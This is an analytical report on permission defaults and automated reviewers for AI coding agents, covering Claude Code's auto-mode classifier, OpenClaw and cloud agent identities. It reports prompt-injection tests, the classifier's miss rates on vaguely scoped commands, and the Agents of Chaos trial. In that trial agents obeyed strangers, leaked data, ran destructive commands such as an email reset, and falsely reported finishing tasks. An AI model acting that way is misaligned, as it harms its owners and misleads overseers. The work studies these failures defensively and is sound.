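Requiring approval from both a human reviewer and the classifier for every command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The testers alone caught 13.6%, and adding a human reviewer to the classifier raises its catch rate by only about half a percentage point. The testers also tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. They caught 15% of the commands it blocked, but only 5% of those it let through (6 of 116). If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

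This is a strong argument against asking people about everything, but a weaker one against asking them about a few selected actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as limited, so a reviewer can read each of five requests but approves the three-hundredth out of habit. The experiment partly supports this. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

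But fresh testers missed 83%, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. The content of the prompts may explain more of it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in existing products show a raw command on a single line, which gives users less information than other kinds of approval do. Fewer prompts would probably help more if each one explained what the command would do.

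With this many testers, the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. The set-up is a bigger source of doubt, because the testers had no code or data of their own at stake, and anyone who assumed the test environment was harmless had little reason to refuse anything. Developers might do better on their own machines, though the testers may have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic designed and paid for the study, and it has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, since the same announcement promotes its models for tasks that run for hours.

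The experiment also counted only the dangerous commands that each side stopped, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100% despite being useless. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in employees' real work, which suggests that it is much more selective than that, but this figure comes from a different test of an earlier version.

### Flagged sessions and simulated attacks

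Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

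These percentages are hard to interpret because they cover only sessions that the safety systems had flagged. Suppose that 10,000 sessions ran in each mode and that 63 in each caused severe harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 sessions in the other mode, the harmful ones would make up 6.3% and 2.4% of the flagged sessions, even though the two modes were equally safe. Users also chose their mode in this period. Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so manual sessions may have included more of the work in which severe harm is possible. The result agrees with the experiment but is only weak additional evidence.

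Two outside organisations tested the classifier at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had disclosed and a set it had withheld.

The other organisation was Trajectory Labs, whose 72 prompt-injection scenarios, mentioned earlier, all failed against Claude models in auto mode. Against the same models in bypass mode, which has no classifier, 0.09% of attempts succeeded. Nearly all the protection in this test therefore came from the models themselves, so the test is little guide to what the classifier adds. In Codex, the automated reviewer cut the success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published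 the results.

On 26 August the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a later attack, outside the 72 scenarios, that worked in three of five runs against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the earlier test's result of zero did not guarantee that attacks would fail. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, had accepted that automated review is better than constant prompts, but pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He would rather give agents no access to data or tools they could use to do harm.

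### Independent tests

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates, mostly on harder questions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode within weeks of its launch, using 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling jobs or clearing out old files. Each request had a clear goal but left the permitted scope deliberately vague. Of the actions that exceeded that scope, 81% went ahead. The classifier does not review edits inside the project folder, which made up more than a third of all the changes. Among the actions it did review, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of those that were fine. Ji and colleagues saw no contradiction with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because ordinary work contains fewer such ambiguous requests.

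In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code in November, using the same 128 requests. They then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could touch, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

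| Agent | What its reviewer reads | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked | Out-of-scope actions approved once the limits were stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | User's messages and agent's commands | 13 of 24 | 19 of 52 | 8% |
| Codex | The same, plus shortened tool output | 78 of 84 | 12 of 116 | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | User's messages and agent's commands | 28 of 35 | 15 of 49 | 20% |

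With the original requests, Claude Code's reviewer blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of acceptable ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Yang and colleagues traced most of the failures to missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared nowhere in the request or the tool output. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The request didn't say that the agent should delete only the user's own files, and the reviewer let it delete a colleague's. A stranger reviewing the command would probably have made the same mistake, though the person who wrote the request might have noticed it.

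With the limits stated, the reviewers also blocked fewer of the permitted actions, only 2% or 3%. When the three agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an action outside them in 384 runs. These are the best results that clear instructions could give, because Yang and colleagues took the limits from the answer key, and a real user might forget one. The percentages for Claude Code are also rough, because its reviewer judged the same 24 actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

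A more capable reviewer did not make up for a lack of clear limits. Stronger models from OpenAI and Alibaba missed about as many actions as before. A stronger Claude model missed only 1 of the 24, but it did so by refusing to give a considered verdict, which Claude Code treats as a block. As a result, it also blocked far more harmless work.

The score for Codex comes from a non-default setup in which Yang and colleagues required approval for commands inside the sandbox. By default, Codex's reviewer handles only requests to leave the workspace, and everything else runs without review inside the sandbox, with the network off. Codex therefore relies first on limits that apply whatever the model decides, while Claude Code relies first on a judgement about each action. Codex's sandbox can keep stolen data from getting out, but it does not stop the agent from deleting the project's own files.

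*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often tasks ended in actual harm. On 682 development tasks, harm occurred in 19.7% with no approval step and in 14.8% with auto mode. On 102 tasks in which the text of the command did not reveal the damage it would do, harm occurred in 71.6% and 62.7%, respectively. Auto mode reduced the rate of harm by about a quarter in the first set and an eighth in the second. They ran auto mode with a Chinese model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so Anthropic's own combination may do better.

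They also tested a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, shows the reviewer what changed, and undoes the changes if the reviewer objects. With the same two models inside Claude Code, this reduced harm to 10.0% on the first set and 6.9% on the second. In a further test outside Claude Code, showing the reviewer the changes cut harm on the second set from 17.6% to 7.8%. It also cut the share of harmless look-alike tasks that the reviewer blocked from 61.8% to 1.0%. A weaker reviewer model also blocked far fewer harmless tasks once it could see the changes, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%, so the method also depends on a capable reviewer.

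Together, these tests suggest that the 89% in Anthropic's experiment holds for commands that are clearly dangerous as written. Automated review does much worse when the danger depends on whose files are involved or on what a program does when it runs.

### Careless and attentive users

Even an imperfect classifier helps a good deal for people who worked in bypass mode or approved every prompt without reading it. But Anthropic's engineers wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for a person who checks every action carefully. Whether the new default lowers the overall level of care therefore depends on how many users checked carefully and how much they caught.

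In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). They found that 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, so care with code did not reliably carry over to approvals. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without a close look (70%) than those who did not (43%), even after adjusting for how much they used agents. The sample was not representative, and the answers were self-reported. Still, the results do not support the idea that warnings alone would make careless users careful.

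Anthropic's experiment cannot show how many users are attentive, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Everybody might catch about one in seven, or one person in seven might catch nearly all of them. If the second is true, even these vigilant testers would have lost only about 4% of their protection by relying on the classifier, which blocked 137 of the 143 commands that people caught. They would lose more on vague requests, where the attentive user knows something that the classifier doesn't, such as whose files the agent was supposed to delete.

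A careful person's attention is therefore probably most useful for setting limits before the work starts. Auto mode's classifier helps by enforcing a limit stated in conversation, such as "don't push", until the user lifts it. But the limit may be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. That saves time, but such a question might have produced the information missing in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

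Some attentive users already work this way. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as deleting whole folders. One of them runs three or four sessions in auto mode at once and checks on them when necessary, but goes back to approving each action when the work affects other teams. This concentrates human attention on spillover harm, where it is most valuable, but it depends on the engineer remembering to switch.

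Automated review may also increase how much work agents do. Anthropic says that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more sets of code changes. If auto mode caused that increase, the average harm per set would have to fall by a fifth for total harm to stay the same.

The new default probably helps most where people stayed in Manual mode but had written very broad allow rules. Auto mode ignores those rules, so their commands go to a reviewer for the first time. People who took the fewest precautions benefit least. Anyone who had made bypass mode their default keeps it unless they accept a one-time offer to switch. Anyone who selects it with a start-up option sees no change, and other software can use the same option when it launches Claude Code. Bypass mode normally still asks before a command deletes the user's home folder, but a recent version added a setting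 that removes this prompt too. Suppose a quarter of sessions started in bypass mode before the change and still do, and each is three times as risky as the other sessions were. Bypass sessions then accounted for half of all incidents before the change, so even a perfect classifier could prevent only the other half.

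## OpenClaw: open-source software with permissive defaults

One program that launched Claude Code in bypass mode was OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a hobby project called Clawdbot, a pun on Claude. Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and the project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw a few days later. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number of copies visible from the internet rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project had more than 370,000 stars on GitHub by August. Stars measure interest, not installations, and nobody knows how many people run OpenClaw.

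### What a new installation can reach

The core of OpenClaw is the gateway, a program that runs continuously and connects a language model the user chooses to chat apps, tools and stored memory. By default, the gateway prompts the agent every 30 minutes to check a list of things that may need attention, so the agent can act even when nobody has messaged it.

On a personal computer, OpenClaw runs with the privileges of the user account that installed it. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues note in *Agents of Chaos* that by default this gives it access to all the files, credentials and services on the machine. If the online shop's developer installed it on the laptop from the earlier example, the agent could read the forgotten cloud key as soon as it started. The agent can also rewrite the files that hold its operating instructions.

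OpenClaw has a sandbox, but the user must switch it on. Even people who install OpenClaw inside Docker, a system for running programs in separate containers, must enable the sandbox with an explicit setting.

Users can extend the agent with skills, which are add-ons that strangers post on a public marketplace called ClawHub. A skill can inherit all the agent's privileges, so a user who installs a malicious one can in effect give its author full use of the account. nextcoreenews (2026) lists an audit by the security company Koi that found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, 335 of them from a single campaign, and a later count of 824 by mid-February.

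### Five command modes

OpenClaw's main control over the agent is a setting that determines which commands may run on the user's machine outside a sandbox. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* describes five options.

| Mode | What happens when the agent wants to run a command |
|---|---|
| Deny | OpenClaw blocks it |
| Allowlist | It runs if it is on the user's list, and OpenClaw silently blocks it if not |
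| Ask | It runs if it is on the list, and otherwise OpenClaw asks the user |
| Auto | It runs if it is on the list, and otherwise an automated reviewer decides or passes the question to the user |
| Full | It runs without a prompt |

The same page recommends `auto` for coding agents under the heading "Recommended default", but the actual default is `full`. According to the current version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, commands on the user's own machine run without a prompt, whether or not they match the list, unless the user tightens the policy. The user can do that in OpenClaw's configuration or in a separate approvals policy on the machine, and the stricter of the two normally applies.

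This default may once have been stricter. An April 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes running commands without approval as "now the default host behavior". In February, Shapira and colleagues wrote that giving their agents unrestricted use of the command line departed from the default settings. The two sources suggest that the project loosened the default in the spring, just after security companies began publishing warnings about it, but neither gives the date or the reason.

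As with Claude Code's allow rules, putting Python on OpenClaw's allowlist permits almost anything. OpenClaw has a setting that requires approval for commands that contain inline code, but it is off by default.

### How OpenClaw overrode Claude Code's default

Some users connect OpenClaw to Claude through Claude Code, which has its own permission modes. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* said that OpenClaw started Claude Code in bypass mode if OpenClaw's own policy was to run everything without approval. That was OpenClaw's default, so a person who installed OpenClaw, connected Claude Code and changed nothing got an agent whose actions neither program checked, despite Anthropic's stricter default for Claude Code.

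In May a user could still prevent this by telling OpenClaw to start Claude in another mode. By July that no longer worked for the continuous Claude sessions that OpenClaw manages. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* for that month states that a fully open policy put these sessions into bypass mode even if the user had configured a different one. Likewise, a restrictive policy put Claude back into its asking mode even if the user had requested bypass. This is simpler for users, who have only one policy to get right, but a mistake in it removes both layers of protection.

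OpenClaw has since stopped using bypass mode. It now starts Claude Code in the default permission mode and answers Claude's permission requests according to OpenClaw's own policy. Users whose policy is "full" still see no ordinary prompts, so for them OpenClaw still removes those checks, but in a different way. The change may also weaken one safeguard. Employers can turn off bypass mode in Claude Code, but that doesn't stop a program from approving requests itself in the default mode. Deny rules are a better safeguard because Anthropic applies them in every mode.

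A framework can also make an upstream product stricter. When a user chooses "auto", OpenClaw makes OpenAI's Codex work in its sandbox and send requests to its automated reviewer where the local Codex rules allow it. These settings replace any looser ones the user had chosen for Codex. In both cases, the last program in the chain determines the setting unless someone further up has locked it.

### Counting the instances on the internet

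The gateway has a web page where its owner controls the agent. If strangers can reach that page, they can try to guess the login or exploit a flaw in the software. Several companies scan the internet for such pages, and their highest count for early 2026 is almost 30 times their lowest.

The February counts appeared in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and, a little later, Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026). *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) gives the most careful of the March counts.

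| Date in 2026 | Instances | Who counted, and how |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys, by the title of the control page |
| 3 February | Over 17,500 | Hunt.io, looking for copies with one particular flaw |
| 9 February | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard, by a live scan that found them on 28,663 internet addresses |
| By 12 February | Over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard, as its scan continued |
| 24 March | About 500,000 | Etay Maor of Cato Networks, by a live search of Censys data during an interview |
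| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts, by a search of Censys data for copies that had just answered a probe |

SecurityScorecard's count more than tripled in a few days, and Constantinescu dates both figures to the same day. Much of the rise must have come from the scanner finding copies that were already there.

The two March figures are harder to reconcile, because both come from Censys data and are only a week apart. According to Maor's account in Claw Times, the number had nearly doubled from 230,000 in the previous week. Both figures can be right only if 87% of the instances disappeared in the next seven days. The two searches much more likely counted different things. CyberDesserts published its query and counted only instances that responded on 30 or 31 March, so 63,070 is the safer figure.

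These numbers don't measure how many agents a stranger could take over. Censys found that most of the pages it could reach still asked for a token. But a token does not help if a flaw in the software lets attackers bypass it, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that 12,812 of the instances in SecurityScorecard's first count were vulnerable to attackers running their own commands. The scans also miss every copy behind a private tunnel or on an ordinary home network. Without a total number of installations, we can't say whether the exposed copies make up 10% of them or 1%.

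### Whether early versions listened to the whole internet

Ma and colleagues quote a Reddit user who wrote that OpenClaw's default configuration accepted connections from any network, which gave anyone who found the address full control. Others say the default accepts connections only from the same computer, known as loopback. Who was careless depends on which account is right. If the Reddit user is right, tens of thousands of people were exposed because they trusted the default, and if not, somebody had to change a setting before they were exposed.

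The project's own documentation mostly contradicts the Reddit user. OpenClaw's *Gateway CLI* (2026), in a version dated 9 January, states that the gateway does not accept connections from beyond the local computer unless it has a login, and the copy for version 2026.1.11, three days later, repeats this. An advisory in GitLab's database, which covers versions up to 2026.2.9, gives loopback (the local computer only) as the default, as does OpenClaw's current *Configuration — gateway*. These sources cover the whole of the January rush, but they don't show what the first versions did in November and December 2025, when far fewer people used the program.

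Docker installations are an important exception. OpenClaw's *Docker networking, providers, and storage* explains that the Docker setup script opens the gateway to the local network, because a program that accepts connections only from inside its own container can't be reached from the computer it runs on. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* warns that connections to a Docker container can bypass the computer's ordinary firewall rules. A user who followed the Docker instructions on a rented server could therefore have exposed the gateway to the public internet without meaning to, though it would still have required a login.

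The network default was strict for most people, but tens of thousands of copies were still publicly exposed. Some owners wanted to reach their agent from a phone or another computer, and opening the gateway is the quickest way to do that. The safer method in the documentation, an encrypted tunnel, takes more work. The default for running commands was loose from at least April, so users were at risk without changing anything.

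### Which defaults became stricter

OpenClaw has tightened several smaller settings. Since version 2026.8.1, a user who clicks "always allow" approves one exact command in one folder. Saved approvals from earlier versions stop working after the upgrade, so the user has to approve those commands again. If a prompt goes unanswered, OpenClaw now refuses the command unless the user has chosen otherwise. The May documentation was inconsistent on this point.

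The gateway also rejects some connections made through unrecognised intermediate servers, which stops remote visitors from passing as local ones. The project has also disabled an old setting that let users turn off the control page's check on which device was connecting. The setting remains in some users' files but has no effect. This is a firmer measure than a better default because users cannot reverse it.

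According to OpenClaw's *Policy as code*, choosing full mode now requires administrator rights. This helps teams whose members log in under their own names, but does little elsewhere, because anyone who connects to the gateway's web interface with the shared token or password automatically gets administrator rights.

The default that matters most, running commands without approval, has not changed since April.

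There is little evidence about the effect of these changes. CyberDesserts reported that exposure fell by about 53% between February and the end of March and credited the publicity, but it calculated the fall by subtracting a Censys figure from a SecurityScorecard figure. Censys's own figures rose from 21,639 to 63,070 over the same two months, though they came from searches using different terms, so they aren't reliably comparable either. CyberDesserts also notes that closing the gateway to the internet removes an installation from the count but leaves the agent with all its access to the machine.

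New defaults also reach only people who update. A company that runs a service on its own servers can change it for everyone at once, but people who run OpenClaw each have to install the new version. Claw Times wrote in March that most had not.

### What users report

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) collected security complaints about OpenClaw from Reddit and GitHub. They used language models to search more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026, checked the results by hand and kept 162 posts. They also kept 180 of the 358 issues labelled as security matters on the project's GitHub page. They sorted the complaints using a standard list of software weaknesses and counted 521 weaknesses in total, since many complaints described more than one.

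Access failures were the largest group, with 184 (35.3%). These included gateways open to the internet, weak logins, and agents that acted outside the limits their owners intended. One user had connected OpenClaw to two chat apps and found it sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Exposure of private data made up 18.4%, and injection, which includes prompt injection, 16.7%.

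The study by Akhond and colleagues is better evidence of what users worry about than of what causes harm. It does not show that access failures cause a third of the harm, because the researchers did not check whether the weaknesses were real, and some Reddit posts repeat what the posters had read in the news. An open gateway is also easy to notice, while a successful prompt injection may leave no sign. Users' advice to one another is consistent with those worries. Of 543 suggestions in the replies, 27% were about limiting access and 17% about isolation, while only 10% were about having a person approve actions. One commenter applied the principle of least privilege by recommending that the agent have its own GitHub token that could only propose changes.

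Ma and colleagues had a language model classify 73,093 Reddit posts, written between 31 January and 26 April 2026, in which people described their own experience with OpenClaw. Most were about whether the agent worked, what it could do on its own, or what it cost. Only 8.2% were mainly about what it could access.

Among the posts that concerned access and reported an outcome, the most common outcome was risk (719 of 2,425). Ma and colleagues found that these users were describing access they had granted when they installed the agent, not damage they had suffered. Users who were content had also decided on access early. One had put OpenClaw on a rented server so that it could not read the files at home.

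If this is right, a safer default would do the most good at installation, because few people reconsider the agent's access later. However, although the classification covers tens of thousands of posts, the conclusion about timing comes from one researcher's close reading of only 20 excerpts for each type of outcome. People who wrote about the agent's independence instead described giving it more access as they went along, and one was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it. Perhaps cautious users set limits at the start, while enthusiastic users keep expanding the agent's access. In that case, a one-time choice at installation would fail to protect the people who most need it.

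One user saw OpenClaw's approval prompts as a sign of a faulty setup and asked how to stop a Mac from requesting permission for things the user had already asked for. Another ran OpenClaw on a machine without a screen, where the prompts never appeared. Users in either position have a strong reason to choose full mode, whatever the documentation recommends.

### The *Agents of Chaos* trial

In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues let 20 AI researchers try to break six OpenClaw agents over two weeks. Four of the agents used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran on its own rented virtual machine, with an email account, permanent storage and access to a Discord chat server. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it, and much of the trial concerned what it would do for them.

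In the first case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent belonging to somebody else, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed but later revealed that a secret existed, and the researcher then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After some pressing, it proposed resetting its whole email setup. It asked twice for confirmation, as a careful agent should before doing something drastic, but it asked the researcher instead of its owner. When the researcher confirmed, Ash went ahead with the reset and could no longer use its email.

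Shapira and colleagues report eleven such cases and at least ten serious security breaches. Agents obeyed people with no authority over them, disclosed private information, ran destructive commands, and used computing resources without limit. Some accepted a false identity, and unsafe behavior spread from one agent to another. In several cases an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the machine showed it hadn't.

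The trial was designed to show that these failures can happen, and it did. Its results can't be used to estimate how often they happen, because 20 experts were looking for them and nobody counted the attempts systematically. The set-up was also looser than normal. The agents could run any command, in some cases with full control of the machine, and they dealt with strangers. OpenClaw's security guidance is written for gateways where everyone with access trusts one another, and it recommends separate gateways for people who do not. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow this guidance.

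That makes the trial a poor guide to OpenClaw with its February 2026 settings, but a fair picture of a careless deployer, since inviting an agent into a group chat takes no special skill. The team's isolation did keep the agents off everyone's personal computers, as intended. Ash disabled its email, but it had no access to family photographs or bank logins.

### Frameworks for developers

OpenClaw is a finished product, ready to act. Most other agent frameworks are libraries that programmers use to build their own agents. The best known include LangGraph, CrewAI, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Microsoft's Agent Framework. An agent built with one of these starts with few or no tools, and the developer has to write or connect each one. This is much closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults than OpenClaw's starting point, where the agent can use whatever its owner can.

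Once the developer has added a tool, though, the agent can use it freely by default. As of early 2026, LangGraph paused for a person only where the developer had written a pause into the program. In CrewAI, human review of a task was off by default, and so was the agent's ability to run code it had written. The OpenAI and Microsoft frameworks let developers mark a tool as needing approval, and ran unmarked tools without asking. OpenAI's also kept a record of each run by default, which helps explain failures but does not prevent them. All four frameworks left isolation largely to the developer.

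These choices are defensible, because the library's author cannot know whether a tool called "send" posts a draft to a test folder or an invoice to a customer. But they make safety depend on the developer remembering to protect each dangerous tool. A developer who connects a terminal and forgets to protect it has built an agent with much the same powers as OpenClaw in full mode.

### What suppliers can still control

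A company that sells access to a model can respond to a reckless customer by training the model to refuse, changing the defaults in its own software, or closing the account. These measures work only while the customer uses that company's model. OpenClaw works with many models, and four of the six agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on one that users can download and keep.

A deployer who dislikes a supplier's restrictions can therefore escape them by switching to a downloadable model, though it may be less capable. The people most willing to accept a less capable model are likely to be those the restrictions were meant for, so a strict supplier may end up with safer customers without making the world much safer.

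As with a downloaded model, nobody can recall a copy of OpenClaw or force its owner to update it. Anyone can edit the code to remove a check, but few people will. Many users in the study by Ma and colleagues struggled just to install the program, and people who find that hard are unlikely to rewrite it. If the project made auto the default instead of full, most new users would probably keep it. The project could do little more than warn the smaller group who chose full mode on purpose.

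Hosting companies, employers and governments have more power over that group. About half of the 63,070 instances that CyberDesserts found were hosted by three Chinese companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. A hosting company can see which of its machines have an open gateway and can warn the owner or block the connection. Many people who use a large downloadable model also rent the hardware to run it, because it is too big for an ordinary computer, so the company that rents it to them has some control too. Employers and governments can restrict the machines they own. On 11 March 2026 the Chinese authorities stopped state-run companies and government agencies from installing OpenClaw on office devices, but the restriction did not cover the private users and start-ups who rent servers.

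None of these measures affects a person who runs both the agent and the model on a home computer. But the agent can do little harm to others without using somebody else's service, such as an email provider, a bank, GitHub or a cloud platform. Each of these services can check the agent's credential, whichever model sent the request.

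## Cloud platforms: identities and credentials for agents

A service that checks an agent's credential can enforce only the limits attached to that credential. If the shop's agent signs in with the developer's own key, the cloud provider treats the agent as the developer and allows everything the developer may do. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer services that give agents their own identities, so customers can set narrower limits for them.

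### Borrowed authority and an agent's own identity

An agent can act on a user's authority or on its own. Users usually lend their authority through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The application receives a token with a fixed scope. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) points out that a fixed scope suits agents badly, because an agent may come up with an action that nobody considered when choosing the scope.

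An agent that borrows a user's authority can never do more than the user could, but the log may attribute all its actions to the user. An agent with its own identity can have less access than any employee, and the log can show which actions were the agent's. But anyone who can give such an agent instructions can also use its permissions, including people who lack those permissions themselves, as happened with Hardy's compiler.

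Ibrahim and Li propose combining the two. The agent has its own identity but works only when a user has delegated something to it, and the system checks every action against both the agent's permissions and the delegated ones. A junior employee then gains no extra access by going through the agent, and the agent does not get all of a senior employee's access. Amazon's and Microsoft's services support this kind of delegation, but they also let an agent sign in as itself without a user, which an unattended overnight job may need.

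### One request, step by step

Suppose the shop moves its agent to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). An employee asks the agent for a customer's delivery address, which is in another company's sales system. If the shop uses all the controls in AWS's *Features of AgentCore Identity* and related documentation, the request goes like this:

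1. The employee signs in to the shop's web app, which sends the agent the request and a signed token that identifies the employee.
2. AgentCore checks this token and issues a second one that names both the employee and the agent, as AWS explains in a worked example. Only then does the agent start.
3. If the agent has not used the sales system for this employee before, the employee sees a consent page and agrees.
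4. AgentCore obtains a token that the sales system will accept and stores it in an encrypted vault. According to AWS, only the same agent working for the same employee can use it.
5. The model asks for the address. The request goes through a gateway between the agent and its tools, which compares it with the shop's policy and allows or refuses it.
6. The sales system checks the token's scope and returns the address, and AgentCore logs the operation.

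The model makes the request in the fifth step, but the gateway alone decides whether to allow it. If a planted instruction causes the model to request the whole customer list, the gateway applies the same rule as it would if the request were a mistake. Administrators write the rules in Cedar, a policy language with exact meanings. They can also describe a rule in ordinary English and have the service translate it (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) notes that similar systems are only correct if the translation preserves the intended restriction, so somebody should read the Cedar version before relying on it.

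This protection works only if the customer attaches a policy, after which the gateway blocks everything the policy does not allow. AWS states that the policy covers the tool traffic that goes through the gateway, so if the shop also gives its agent a terminal with open network access, the agent can bypass the gateway and contact the sales system directly.

### Keeping the credential from the agent

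An agent can't leak a credential it never receives. According to study notes on the blog Barking Iguana, AgentCore never gives the agent the long-term secret or the refresh token, which can be used to get new access tokens. The agent's program therefore handles, and could leak, at most a token that soon expires.

Zhou and Zhang describe two research systems that keep the credential with an intermediary. In MiniScope, the intermediary passes on the agent's requests during a session without showing the agent any reusable credential. In SUDP, the user approves an exact description of one operation, and a custodian that holds the credential carries out only that operation. An agent misled by a planted instruction could not get approval for one payment and then make a different one.

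An intermediary prevents theft of the credential but not every misuse, because the agent can still request anything the rules allow. It also has to hold the only copy. Parkinson and colleagues call this the most demanding assumption of their design, since tools often keep credentials that nobody has accounted for. An agent could use the cloud key forgotten in a file on the developer's laptop to bypass any intermediary, and a token with far too much access contributed to the database deletion at the company PocketOS.

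Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen credential is useful. GitHub, for example, can issue tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories. But an agent can copy a file in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of their proposal, "elastic least privilege", in which an agent starts with little access and uses up a limited budget as it requests temporary extensions. A planted instruction makes the agent request one private repository after another, and the budget runs out once the agent has access to eight. By then it has had access to each for between 11 and 18 minutes, long enough to read a great deal of code. Their strict version of Meta's Rule of Two stops the code from leaking by barring the agent from writing to a public repository for the rest of the session. The researchers chose the numbers to show how the design works, so they are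 not evidence of how well it would do in practice.

### How Amazon and Microsoft differ

Microsoft's service, Entra Agent ID, is part of Entra, the company's system for controlling who can sign in to what. It became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to HubSite 365's *Microsoft Entra*.

| | Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Microsoft Entra Agent ID |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | Created automatically with the agent's runtime | Created from a blueprint shared by agents of the same kind |
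| **Access if the customer changes nothing** | Very broad if Amazon's starter toolkit creates the agent's role | Depends on what the blueprint passes on |
| **How access ends** | Tokens expire, but the software can renew them automatically | A default policy covers inactive agents |
| **Check outside the model** | For each tool request, if the customer has attached a policy to the gateway | When the agent asks Entra for a token |

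A blueprint is a template. Microsoft's example is a "Sales Assistant Agent" used by many teams, with a single blueprint that records its name, its publisher and permissions such as reading the signed-in user's calendar. This saves work but creates a shared point of failure. Compass Security (2026), a security company that examined the service, explains that the blueprint holds the credentials while each agent's identity holds its permissions. Someone who steals the blueprint's credentials may therefore be able to act as every agent made from it. Semperis, another security company, adds that every blueprint can by default create, change and remove agent identities. This is close to a true weakest link, because carefully limiting one agent's credentials doesn't protect the others if the blueprint's credentials are stolen.

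Microsoft also sets some limits that customers cannot loosen. Compass Security reports that Microsoft restricts which highly privileged roles an agent can hold. This limit protects even the least careful customers, whereas Amazon's gateway protects only those who set it up.

Microsoft says each blueprint must have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for the agent. The sponsor may have trouble finding out what the agent has done, however. Microsoft acknowledges that its audit logs do not distinguish agent identities from other kinds by default, and without that distinction a separate identity loses one of its main advantages. The usual process for asking an administrator to approve a permission also does not work correctly for agents, so users have to contact the administrator themselves. Administrators who get tired of these requests may grant more than the agent needs to avoid being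 asked again.

On either platform, expiry rules can make an agent's access seem more limited than it is. AgentCore rejects expired tokens, but it can also renew tokens automatically, so an agent with short-lived tokens can keep its access until somebody withdraws the permission behind them. Entra has a default policy for inactive agents, and policies for the rest of an agent's lifecycle are in preview, according to EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*. An inactivity policy helps with forgotten agents, but it doesn't apply to an over-privileged agent that works every day.

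### An over-broad default at Amazon

An AgentCore agent also has a role, which determines what it can reach in the customer's AWS account. Amazon's starter toolkit creates the role automatically, and AWS advertises that "One command creates everything you need". Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that these roles covered the whole account instead of the one agent.

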